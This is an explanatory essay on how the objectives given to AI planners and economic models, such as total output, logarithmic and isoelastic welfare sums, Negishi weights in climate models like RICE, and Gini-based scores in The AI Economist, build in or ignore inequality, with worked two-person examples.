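# How inequality enters or drops out when AI systems optimize economic totals

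## What an aggregate objective is, and three roles inequality can play in it

An aggregate objective is a single number for a whole population that someone tries to make as large as possible. Examples include a country's total output, tax revenue, the money value of a program's benefits, and estimated wellbeing added up over everyone. Governments have long judged policies partly by such totals. AI gives them a new use, because a system that searches for the best tax schedule or the best way to allocate hospital beds needs a number by which to compare the options. The choice of number determines whether inequality in people's outcomes affects the search, and it can do so without anyone intending it.

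Here, a planner is whoever or whatever chooses the policy or the allocation, such as a finance ministry or a trained AI system. In *LLM Economist* (2025), for instance, a language model sets marginal tax rates (the tax on each extra dollar of income) for simulated workers, and the researchers score the results for the whole population. Many other AI planners are trained by reinforcement learning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces as learning to act through interaction. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its later behavior in response. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, so an action that brings little reward now can still be right if it leads to more later.

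*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how this applies to policy. The planner's action is a tax schedule or a similar rule, simulated citizens respond by changing how much they work or consume, and both sides learn from the payoffs. The planner's reward is the aggregate objective. If the distribution of income affects that reward neither directly nor through the total, training doesn't push the planner toward equality or away from it.

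### Two people and three possible distributions

Suppose a planner can bring about one of three pairs of incomes for two people: (90, 10), (60, 30) or (40, 40).

| Incomes | Total | Sum of logarithms | Lowest income | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 10) | 100 | 6.80 | 10 | 0.40 |
| (60, 30) | 90 | 7.50 | 30 | 0.17 |
| (40, 40) | 80 | 7.38 | 40 | 0 |

Given the same options and facts, a planner that maximizes the total chooses (90, 10), one that maximizes the sum of natural logarithms chooses (60, 30), and one that maximizes the lowest income chooses (40, 40). Adding logarithms ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the incomes, which gives 900 for (90, 10), 1,800 for (60, 30) and 1,600 for (40, 40).

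Each of these rules is a social welfare function, which turns everyone's outcomes into one score for the whole population. The rules differ in each person's welfare weight, which is how much the score rises when that person gains one more unit. Under the total, everyone's weight is 1. Under the sum of logarithms, it is 1 divided by the person's income, so at (90, 10) a small gain counts nine times as much if it goes to the poorer person. The worst-off rule puts all the weight on whoever has least. Inequality aversion is how fast the weights fall as people become better off. It is zero for the total and has no upper limit.

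The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality itself. It is the average income gap across all ordered pairs of people (including each person paired with themselves), divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. With only two people, it cannot exceed 0.5. The coefficient does not measure how much income there is, so incomes of (1, 1) and (40, 40) both score 0. A planner that only minimized the coefficient could therefore choose an outcome in which everyone is equally poor.

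Economists often start from a weaker standard than any of these scores. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This standard can't rank the three options above, because every move between them makes one person worse off. When (90, 10) changes to (60, 30), for example, one person loses 30 and the other gains 20. A move from (90, 10) to (95, 10) would be a Pareto improvement, and it would raise both the total and the sum of logarithms. It would also raise the Gini coefficient slightly and leave the lowest income unchanged.

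### Inequality as an end, a constraint or an instrument

Inequality is an end when it changes the score directly, whatever else it causes. We can test for this by moving money from the richer person to the poorer, with the total fixed, and checking whether the score changes. If (60, 30) becomes (50, 40), the total is still 90, but the sum of logarithms rises from 7.50 to 7.60 and the lowest income from 30 to 40, so inequality is an end under both of those rules. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) also makes inequality an end, because it multiplies a simulated economy's equality by its productivity and treats the product as an indicator of overall social welfare. "End" here describes the formula, not the motive for choosing it. Someone may choose logarithms only because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, with no objection to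 inequality as such.

Inequality can also act as a constraint. The planner then maximizes a total but may not exceed a set limit on inequality, or let anyone's income fall below a set minimum. With the instruction "maximize the sum, with nobody below 25", the planner has to reject (90, 10) and choose (60, 30), which lowers total income by 10. The sum of logarithms leads to the same choice, but the two planners disagree if a fourth option, (66, 25), is added. The planner with the floor switches to it, because the total is now 91 and nobody is below 25. The planner that adds logarithms stays at (60, 30), since the new option scores only 7.41. Among options that meet the floor, the constrained planner picks the one with the highest total, however unequal the incomes are.

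Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, give an example in which an inequality-averse objective and a fairness constraint lead to very different decisions. Half the population belongs to each of two groups, and an algorithm that can see only a person's group must decide whom to treat. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other need treatment, a planner who scores decisions by the groups' wellbeing, with any degree of inequality aversion, treats everyone in the high-need group and no one in the other. The decision is then right for 80 percent of each group. Equalized odds, a common fairness constraint, requires that people with the same need have the same chance of treatment in both groups. Because the algorithm sees only the group, it must then treat both groups at the same rate, and the average share of right decisions falls to 50 percent. Treating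 everyone would satisfy the constraint, but the decision would be right for 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other.

Liang and Lu find that the welfare planner's loss from obeying the constraint grows with that planner's aversion to inequality between the groups. They also prove that for any welfare planner of this kind, and any planner bound by one of four standard parity constraints, there is some population for which the two choose differently, though they may well agree for other populations. In the example, a minimum level of wellbeing for each group, set at 50 percent right decisions, would have done no harm, so the harm depends largely on which quantity the constraint limits. The two methods can also be combined. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) recommends social welfare functions as objectives for AI partly because standard optimization software can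 handle constraints in the same problem.

In its remaining role, inequality is an instrument, which means it matters only because it raises or lowers the total. So far the totals of 100, 90 and 80 have been fixed. Suppose instead that the person with 10 cannot afford training, and the lost skills reduce the total under the most unequal option from 100 to 85. A planner that maximizes only the total now chooses (60, 30). If instead the prospect of a high income leads people to work more and the total rises to 110, the same planner has a stronger reason to choose the unequal option. Only evidence about work and investment can show whether inequality raises or lowers the total.

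If the totals do not respond to inequality, and the planner maximizes the sum with no floor or ceiling, inequality has no role. Incomes of (50, 50), (90, 10) and (100, 0) all score 100, and (101, 0) scores higher than all three. This fourth case is easy to produce by accident, because it can result from specifying a total and nothing else.

### Where the social welfare function came from

The economist Abram Bergson introduced the social welfare function in 1938 and Paul Samuelson elaborated it in 1947, according to Pattanaik's entry *Social Welfare Function* in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics. Their function assigns a number to each complete description of the state of a society, and a higher number means more social welfare. Both men stressed that the form of the function depends on value judgments. The usual first judgment is the Pareto principle, that a change which benefits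 someone and harms nobody is an improvement. As the two-person example shows, this principle leaves most of the ranking open. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, quote Samuelson's remark that "any possible opinion is admissible" about the rest. They conclude that the function was useless for policy decisions because its inventors left its mathematical form unspecified. An AI planner needs a specified function, so somebody has to supply the missing value judgments.

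Kenneth Arrow used the same name in 1951 for something different, a rule that ranks options for society using only each person's own ranking of them. He proved that with three or more options, no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions for every possible set of individual rankings. Pattanaik illustrates what Arrow's framework leaves out with a move from (98, 2) to (97, 3). Many people would call it an improvement because the person who gains is much worse off than the one who loses, but a rule based only on individual rankings cannot take that reason into account. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Arrow's theorem therefore does not apply to Bergson's and Samuelson's function, which can rest on comparisons of wealth or of bundles of goods between people. The scores in the two-person example likewise rest on comparisons of income.

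### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument that the right social welfare function is a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain its main version. One premise is that each person's good and the good of society both follow expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Another is a Pareto principle for gambles, which states that if two gambles are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall.

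The central step needs only two coin tosses. In one, both people get 90 on heads and both get 10 on tails. In the other, one person gets 90 and the other 10, and the coin decides who gets which. If people care only about their own income, each faces an even chance of 90 or 10 either way, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. Write V for the value to society of a pair of incomes. Expected utility theory then gives

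V(90, 90) + V(10, 10) = V(90, 10) + V(10, 90).

If we set V(10, 10) to zero, the value of both people doing well equals the sum of the values of each doing well alone. The same reasoning works for any pair of income levels, so social value must be a sum of one number per person, which is that person's utility.

Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will object to calling the two tosses equally good, because the second is certain to end in inequality and the first is certain not to. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on other grounds but accepts that a belief in the intrinsic value of equality is a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles.

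Even someone who accepts every premise of the argument need not conclude that a planner should add up incomes, because the utilities in the sum come from attitudes to risk. A person who finds a certain 50 just as good as an even chance of 90 or 10 may have utility in proportion to income, and with two such people the sum of utilities is highest at (90, 10). A more cautious person might find a certain 30 just as good as the gamble. Logarithmic utility fits that attitude and makes (60, 30) the best option. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) makes the general point that a utilitarian is indifferent to how a fixed total of utility is spread but need not be indifferent to income inequality. As caution becomes extreme, the formula approaches the worst-off rule, which Liang and Lu associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

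There is also a dispute about what the utilities measure. Amartya Sen objected that a sum of utilities is a sum of wellbeing only if utility rises linearly with wellbeing. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, for example, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have 5 units of wellbeing each than when one has 10 and the other has none, though total wellbeing is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism, but think it matters because it links the right attitude to risk with the right attitude to inequality. Greaves replies to Sen that "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to adopt the scale that utilities provide.

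*To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), a questionnaire experiment, tested whether people rank risky money payoffs by the same principles as distributions of income among persons, and found systematic differences that held across cultures. This is evidence against using people's attitudes to gambles to infer how much inequality a planner should accept. The finding does not undermine Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns what is better, but a designer who wants the planner to reflect public attitudes to inequality would have to ask about inequality directly.

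### The order of the choices

The designer of a planner must first decide what to add up, since a total in money can ignore who gains. To treat inequality as an end, the designer must also choose a formula and how much inequality aversion to build into it. Instead, or in addition, the designer can set limits on inequality. In every case, the evidence on whether inequality itself changes the total still matters, as does the option of having the planner maximize the total and leaving distribution to taxes and transfers. The same choices come up, often less visibly, when researchers train a planner in a simulated economy, when an agency uses predictions to allocate scarce help, and when a user asks a language model to divide something up. Someone then has to check what the finished system actually optimizes.

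## Choosing what to add up: output, money or wellbeing

Suppose a city can retime its traffic lights to save one hour for one of two people. The first earns 100,000 a year and would pay at most 50 for the hour. The second earns 10,000 and would pay at most 10. Measured by willingness to pay, the hour is worth five times as much to the first person, so a planner that adds up money gives it to the first. But 50 is a two-thousandth of the first person's income, while 10 is a thousandth of the second's. If the wellbeing from an extra unit of money is inversely proportional to income, as it is under logarithmic utility, the second person gains twice as much from the hour, so a planner that adds up wellbeing gives it to the second.

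The two planners reach different results because they add up different things, and neither has a rule about inequality. The choice of unit can remove distribution from the problem before any optimization starts. This can happen in several ways, some of them hard to spot in a finished model.

### Output

Total output is the quantity of each thing an economy produces, multiplied by its price and added up. The sum does not record who receives the goods.

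We can compare total output without considering who has the income if the economy produces more of everything, but not if one good rises and another falls. Suppose Ann thinks a loaf of bread is worth two bottles of wine, and Ben thinks a bottle is worth two loaves. Plan 1 produces four loaves and two bottles, and Plan 2 produces two loaves and four bottles. If Ann has all the income, prices follow her tastes, and Plan 1 is worth ten bottles while Plan 2 is worth eight. If Ben has all the income, Plan 2 is worth ten loaves and Plan 1 is worth eight. Interfluidity's *Welfare economics*, a series of blog essays, concludes that with such trade-offs nobody can say whether an economy has grown without comparing what things are worth to different people. Market prices do give an answer, but it depends on the distribution of income that produced those prices.

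### Willingness to pay

Surplus is the amount people would pay for something minus the cost of providing it. It includes things with no market price, such as the saved hour, and reflects how strongly people want them. If two people with the same income would pay 50 and 10 for an hour, the gap is good evidence that the first wants it more. If their incomes differ, the gap may also reflect ability to pay. The person who offers 10 may hardly care about the hour, or may badly need it and have little money.

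If the city has a thousand such hours to give out, one at a time, and the two offers stay the same, the first person gets all thousand. By the same measure, a burden such as a noisy depot should go wherever people would pay least to keep it away, which will often be where they are poorest.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The usual defense of adding up money is a test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that the change would be a Pareto improvement if the winners did pay, and that the imagined payments are in goods or money, never utility. The test therefore seems to avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. If the second person, who is poorer, already has the hour, transferring it to the first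 passes because the first could pay 30 and both would be better off. The transfer still passes if the first pays nothing and the second loses the hour without compensation.

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can contradict itself. In the example of Ann and Ben, suppose that Ben owns everything under Plan 1 (four loaves and two bottles) and Ann owns everything under Plan 2 (two loaves and four bottles). The move from Plan 1 to Plan 2 passes because Ann could give Ben the four bottles and keep two loaves, where before she had nothing. The bottles are worth eight loaves to Ben, as much as everything he had under Plan 1. The move back also passes, because Ben could give Ann the four loaves and keep two bottles. The loaves are worth eight bottles to Ann, as much as everything she had under Plan 2. A program that accepted every change that passes the test could alternate between the two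 plans forever.

*Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* notes that lawyers and philosophers have used this possibility to question benefit-cost analysis, and quotes one of them, Markovits, who thinks it invalidates the test. How much it matters probably depends on the policy. The example needs a change that moves a lot of income between people with different tastes, which a tax reform might do but new traffic lights won't.

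Lozada (2021) describes a worse failure, in which a change passes Kaldor's version of the test even though it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose Ann starts with four loaves of bread and Ben with four bottles of wine. Ann values a loaf as much as two bottles, and Ben values a bottle as much as two loaves. The economy then produces five of each, but Ann gets all the wine and Ben gets all the bread. Ann goes from the equivalent of eight bottles to five, and Ben from the equivalent of eight loaves to five. The change still passes because redistributing the bread and wine could make both better off than they were at the start.

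In practice, analysts often skip the question of compensation and add up people's compensating variations. A person's compensating variation is the amount of money that would cancel a change's effect on them. For a winner, it is the most they would pay for the change, and for a loser, it is the least they would accept, counted as a negative. Blackorby and Donaldson argue that this sum isn't a reliable stand-in even for the Kaldor-Hicks test, since it can be positive when no possible compensation would leave everyone better off. Ruling out reversals would require all households to have almost identical preferences of a special mathematical form, which real households do not have.

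### One person standing in for a population

A model can measure wellbeing and still leave out distribution if it contains only one person, whom economists call a representative agent. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes some climate-economy models that do this. Climate-economy models combine a simplified economy with a simplified climate and search for the best path of emission cuts. Those with a single region, such as William Nordhaus's DICE, take the world's average consumption per person, compute the utility of that average, and multiply it by the number of people.

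The model's utility curve would penalize inequality if it were applied to each person's income, but averaging first removes the penalty. Incomes of (90, 10) and (50, 50) both average 50, so both score 7.82, which is twice the natural logarithm of 50. Adding up each person's own logarithm would give the unequal pair only 6.80.

The curve still affects comparisons between periods. Stanton gives the standard formula for the discount rate, the yearly rate at which these models mark down future costs and benefits:

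r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the discount for time as such, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people become richer (1 for logarithmic utility). If consumption per head grows by 2 percent a year, people fifty years from now will be about 2.7 times as rich on average, so with η at 1, a dollar of damage to them counts as 37 cents even when ρ is zero. This favors the present generation, which pays for the emission cuts, over the richer generation that would suffer the damage. But because the discount is based on average consumption, a dollar of damage to someone who is as poor in fifty years as the poor are today also counts as 37 cents.

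### Negishi weights in RICE

Dividing the world into regions brings income differences back into the model. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) introduced RICE, a regional version of DICE with logarithmic utility. When such a model adds up the regions' utilities, an extra dollar adds more to the total in a poor region than in a rich one. If the model allows resources to move between regions in any way, the best policy is to equalize incomes across the world. One group of modelers, quoted by Stanton, feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment."

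Their solution came from the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that one can find a market equilibrium by maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, provided the weights are right. Each weight has to be the inverse of that person's marginal utility, the value to them of one more unit of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, so the Negishi weight is simply consumption. The saved hour shows the effect, with income standing in for consumption:

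| | Earns 100,000 | Earns 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay for the hour | 50 | 10 |
| Gain in utility (willingness to pay ÷ income) | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Negishi weight | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Weighted gain | 50 | 10 |

The weights exactly cancel the conversion from money into wellbeing. They also make the existing distribution optimal, whatever it is. If two people have incomes of (90, 10), their weights are 90 and 10, and the score is 90 times the logarithm of the first income plus 10 times the logarithm of the second. The score is 428 at (90, 10) and 391 at (50, 50), and no other division of 100 scores higher than (90, 10). If the two had started from (10, 90), the same procedure would have made that division optimal.

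Stanton explains that a climate modeler first runs the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions, then sets each region's weight in each period to the inverse of its marginal utility and runs the model again. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, lists three reasons for adopting these weights. They are a convenient way to compute a market equilibrium. They prevent transfers between regions, which the modelers considered politically unrealistic. They also produce a single global carbon price (a charge per ton of carbon dioxide), which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in money.

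The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a modeler who thinks transfers won't happen can forbid them as a constraint and still count everyone's wellbeing equally. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on Stanton's article, makes the same objection, arguing that even if redistribution never comes, a good policy gives equal weight to its effects on each person's utility. Lang did this calculation in a twelve-region version of RICE, with no transfers in any of the three runs.

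| | Carbon price in 2025 (dollars per ton) | Peak warming | Total industrial emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 25 | 3.00°C | baseline |
| Equal weights, one world price | 29 | 2.93°C | 5% lower |
| Equal weights, regional prices | 5 (Africa) to 338 (US) | 2.60°C | 21% lower |

Removing the Negishi weights changes rather little under a single world carbon price, and most of the difference appears when prices can vary by region. Each region then cuts emissions until cutting one more ton would reduce wellbeing by the same amount in every region, rather than cost the same amount of money. As a result, rich regions cut far more than under the Negishi weights, and the poorest three emit more. The US price is about 68 times the African one, close to the ratio of the two regions' Negishi weights (roughly 70 to 1 in 2025). Rich regions lose overall from these prices, although every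 region consumes more after 2150 because of reduced climate damage. Different prices might also move emissions from regions with high prices to regions with low ones, and Lang suggests border charges on carbon and binding emission targets to prevent that.

The discount rate, ρ, matters more than the regional weights. Lowering it from the 1.5 percent used in these runs to 0.1 percent raises the Negishi-weighted price from 25 to about 100 dollars and reduces peak warming to 1.84°C.

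Counting people equally does not necessarily lead to stricter climate policy. Lang proves, in a model with a rich and a poor region, that equal weights raise a single world price only if the poor region would choose a higher price than the rich one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price averages the regions' preferred prices by "one dollar, one vote", while equal weights come close to "one person, one vote". In RICE, Africa would choose 64 dollars, the United States 30 and Russia 7. The result for a single price depends heavily on Africa. When Lang gave Africa the same temperature damage as the United States, peak warming under equal weights went back to 3.00°C. The 15 percent increase in the single price is therefore only as reliable as RICE's estimates of damage in Africa.

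Stanton's main complaint is that the Negishi-weighted models are inconsistent. They assume that a dollar matters less to richer people when comparing the present with the future, but drop that assumption when comparing Europe with Africa. The modelers' defense is that they were describing markets, not recommending a distribution. Nordhaus and Yang wrote that RICE takes the world "as it is" and looks for an efficient policy given existing incomes. Their results do not always favor the rich, as they found that high-income countries may be the main losers from cooperation. Nordhaus later conceded, in a passage that Lang quotes, that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximization has "no compelling normative properties." The modelers' defense is reasonable for someone simulating a market, but not for someone who has an AI planner choose policies by the same score,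 because the planner's choices are recommendations.

### What the learning versions reward

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE-N, which replaces the central optimizer with reinforcement learning. Each region is a separate program that learns how to negotiate, trade and cut emissions. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023), an outside assessment of the framework, describes a separate reward for each region, based on that region's labor and consumption. Rawat gives the reward as the utility of consumption per head, on a curve from the family that includes the logarithm.

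No region's reward includes another region's wellbeing, and training does not add the rewards together, so regional weights, whether Negishi's or any others, play no part. The programs therefore don't learn to take account of inequality between regions, and averaging per head hides inequality within each region. Zhang and colleagues report that two negotiation procedures distributed the costs of cutting emissions more equitably than no negotiation, with a minor drop in production. This is a finding about the outcome, since the reward has no term for equity. Choosing between the procedures by a world total would still require deciding how to add up the regions.

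Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, use money-like costs instead of utility. Each of four simulated countries tries to minimize its own climate damage plus its spending on climate policy, with an added penalty in some runs for breaking an agreement. The countries are identical, so income differences cannot appear, and the paper lists this among its limitations. The burden can still be unequal. Under agreements without penalties and with medium climate damage, the countries' shares of the total effort ranged from 13 to 46 percent. The collective reward, the sum of all four countries' rewards, reflects that spread only because costs rise with the square of effort, so the same total effort costs more when it is divided unevenly.

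*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a model built to study fairness, but the model gives every region the same global reward. The reward combines several objectives in a linear formula, so a poor region's losses get extra weight only if one of those objectives provides it. The paper says its regions may also be too coarse for insights about equity.

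### The case for counting money, and the reply

There are good reasons to add up money. Nobody can observe utility directly, but people reveal something about their willingness to pay when they buy things, choose jobs or pay to save time. Money also gives a common unit for an hour of travel, a ton of carbon and a hospital bed. The analyst does not have to say whose gain matters more, a judgment many economists think they should not make. Some add that taxes can correct the distribution afterwards.

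A total of wellbeing, unlike a total of money, depends on a curve that somebody has to choose. Stanton, who opposes the Negishi weights, accepts that economics has no standard value for η. In the example of the saved hour, who gets the hour depends on η. At 1, the poorer person gains twice as much wellbeing from it as the richer person, and at 1.5, the value used in Lang's runs, about six times as much. Below about 0.7, the hour goes to the richer person.

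But adding up money does not avoid the judgement, because equal weights on money need a defense just as unequal ones do. Giving the hour to the person who would pay 50 treats a unit of money as equally important whoever has it, which is the same as setting η to zero. As the table for the saved hour shows, it is also the same as adding up logarithmic utilities and giving the first person ten times the weight of the second. One modeler whom Stanton quotes openly called the Negishi weights "dollar voting rights." Blackorby and Donaldson go further and argue that the ethical judgements behind a sum of compensating variations are indefensible.

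The argument from observability is about measurement and doesn't settle what to maximize. A designer can estimate willingness to pay from what people do, then decide separately how much each person's money should count. The 50 and the 10 are useful data under either objective.

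## Writing inequality into the objective

A planner that counts people's gains unequally needs a rule for setting the weights. Fixing each person's weight in advance does not work well. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a delivery company whose learning system maximizes completed deliveries and neglects some locations. The engineers raise the weights on those locations, and the system neglects others instead. The common formulas avoid this by basing a person's weight on how well off that person currently is. They also ignore who gets which amount, so (60, 30) and (30, 60) get the same score.

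### Weights that depend on income

The best-known family converts each person's income x into a score and adds up the scores:

u(x) = x^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or ln x when ε is 1

Economists call this curve isoelastic, and ε is the inequality aversion. A person's welfare weight is 1 divided by x^ε, so at (60, 30) the poorer person's weight is 2^ε times the richer person's. An extra unit for the poorer person counts the same as one for the richer person when ε is 0, twice as much when ε is 1, and four times as much when ε is 2. Climate modelers use the same curve but write η for ε. *FairDICE* (2025), which applies the formula to reinforcement learning, uses α.

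The raw scores are hard to read, and at ε = 2 they are negative. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson instead used the equally distributed equivalent, the income that would give the same score if everyone had it (summarized in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026). For (60, 30), this equivalent is 45 at ε = 0, 42.4 at ε = 1 and 40 at ε = 2, and it approaches 30 as ε grows. A planner with ε = 1 would therefore give up about 5 of the total 90 to make the two incomes equal. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same conversion for learned policies.

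Nash welfare is the product of the incomes, so it ranks options the same way as the sum of logarithms (ε = 1). It comes from John Nash's solution to how two bargainers should divide a gain. With incomes of 60 and 30, one more unit adds 60 to the product if it goes to the poorer person and 30 if it goes to the richer. A gain of 10 percent counts the same whoever receives it, so the ranking does not change if one person's outcomes are measured on a larger scale than another's. Fan and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because designers don't have to adjust the scales to match each other. However, the product is zero whenever anyone has nothing. If the planner cannot help one such person at all, every option scores zero, however much it helps the others.

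### Weights that depend on rank

The generalized Gini function sorts incomes from lowest to highest and gives each position a weight:

W = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, with x₁ the lowest income and the weights falling from w₁ to w_N

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) requires every weight to be positive and the weights to decrease strictly from the poorest person to the richest. Any gain then raises the score, and so does any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one that leaves the richer person ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which the paper uses in one example, (60, 30) scores 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36.

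The worst-off rule is the extreme case, with w₁ = 1 and every other weight 0. It gives (60, 30) a score of 30, which stays the same however much more the richer person gains. Fan and colleagues mention a version that breaks ties by the next-lowest income.

| Rule | (60, 30) is as good as an equal income of | Poorer person's weight relative to the richer person's |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 45 | 1 |
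| Isoelastic, ε = 1 (same ranking as Nash) | 42.4 | 2 |
| Isoelastic, ε = 2 | 40 | 4 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 36 | 4 |
| Worst-off | 30 | all the weight |

At (60, 30), the third and fourth rules both give the poorer person four times the weight of the richer one, but they produce different measures of how bad the inequality is. The ratio of weights falls toward 1 under the isoelastic rule as the gap closes, while under the generalized Gini function it remains 4 even at (60, 59), and the larger weight switches to the other person if the order reverses. A designer who checks the weights at a single distribution could easily miss these differences.

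### What equality times productivity rewards

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated tax planner to maximize equality times productivity. Productivity is total income, S. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N−1), where G is the Gini coefficient and N is the number of people. The factor N/(N−1) makes equality exactly 0 when one person has everything.

The product seems to balance two separate goals, but it is really a sum of incomes weighted by rank. Rank the people from poorest (k = 1) to richest (k = N). The Gini coefficient adds up the income gaps over all ordered pairs and divides by 2NS. In those gaps, the income x_k enters with a plus sign against each of the k−1 poorer people and with a minus sign against each of the N−k richer ones, a net count of 2k−N−1. Every pair appears twice, which cancels the 2 in the denominator:

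Gini = Σ (2k−N−1) x_k / (NS)

Now multiply by N/(N−1), subtract the result from 1, and multiply by S:

equality × productivity = S − Σ (2k−N−1) x_k / (N−1) = Σ [2(N−k)/(N−1)] x_k

For four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so the richest person's gain adds nothing to the score. Incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 100 give a score of 66.7. If the 100 becomes 1,000, productivity rises from 160 to 1,060, equality falls from 0.42 to 0.06, and the score is still 66.7. With two people, the weights are 2 and 0, so the score is twice the lower income and the planner follows the worst-off rule.

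In a large population, the weights decline evenly from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. Only the richest person has a weight of exactly zero, but among 1,000 people the tenth-richest has a weight of only 0.018. The zero comes from the rescaling, since the ordinary Gini coefficient would give the richest person a positive weight of 1/N. Whether the score belongs to the generalized Gini family depends on whether the family's definition allows weights of zero. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows them and so would include the score, while the definition that Siddique and colleagues use excludes it.

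The score also leaves out labor. In *The AI Economist*, each simulated worker's utility rises with money and falls with labor, but productivity counts only the money. Suppose everyone has 100 coins after 10 units of labor, and a new tax schedule leads everyone to do 12 units and end up with 101 coins. Equality is unchanged and productivity rises by 1 percent, so the new schedule scores higher, but each worker's utility falls from 33.7 to 32.1. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second score that does count labor, an average of the workers' utilities weighted by the inverse of their income. They call it utilitarian, although a standard utilitarian sum weights everyone's utility equally.

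### A logarithm that makes a gain count as a loss

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), by Guo, Li and colleagues, each simulated government maximizes a score that multiplies the logarithm of output by 1 minus a Gini coefficient. Guo, Li and colleagues explain that the logarithm reduces the scale of output "for numerical stability." Taking the logarithm of a whole score doesn't change which option is best when outcomes are certain, but here the logarithm applies only to output, and that changes the ranking.

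In a simplified version, the score is the logarithm of total income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient for income (the original measure combines income and wealth). If two people each earn 50, the score is ln 100 × 1, or 4.61. If one person's income rises to 60 and the other's stays at 50, total income rises to 110 and the Gini coefficient to 0.045. The score falls to 4.49, although neither person has lost anything. Without the logarithm, it would have risen from 100 to 105.

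The problem also occurs in large populations. With a total output of one million and a Gini coefficient of 0.4, a gain for anyone in roughly the richest 28 percent lowers the score. The ranking also depends on the unit of account. A move from (50, 50) to (90, 60) lowers the score from 4.61 to 4.51. If we count the same incomes in tens, the move is from (5, 5) to (9, 6), and the score rises from 2.30 to 2.44.

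Guo and colleagues report that their training method lowered income inequality by 5.0 percent and raised average output by 4.1 percent relative to a standard method, so reducing inequality and raising output did not conflict in those runs. But this result concerns how well the method optimizes the score. A government maximizing that score could still prefer lower incomes at the top even if no one else gained.

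### Levelling down, and the difference between equality and priority

Going from (60, 50) back to (50, 50) takes 10 from one person and gives nothing to the other, yet it improves this score. Philosophers call such a change levelling down. If inequality is bad in itself, removing an inequality must be an improvement in at least one way, even when it harms some people and benefits nobody. Derek Parfit objected that such a change doesn't seem to be an improvement in any way.

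Most egalitarians can reply that they value other things besides equality, and so can call (50, 50) better in one respect but worse overall. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) cites another reply from the philosopher Campbell Brown, who asks objectors to explain what it means for one thing to be better than another "in a respect." Neither reply works for the logarithmic score, which ranks (50, 50) higher overall. The same paper argues that levelling down is already common in machine learning, where researchers measure fairness only by comparing groups and enforce it in ways that do avoidable harm to everyone involved.

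Parfit's alternative was the priority view. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and what makes someone badly off is their own condition, not the distance to other people. The isoelastic sum fits this pattern. With ε at 1, an extra unit for a person with 30 has a weight of 1/30, whatever anyone else has. Under the generalized Gini function with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weight is 0.8 if the other person has 60 and 0.2 if the other person has 20. (Strictly, the priority view is about wellbeing, not income.)

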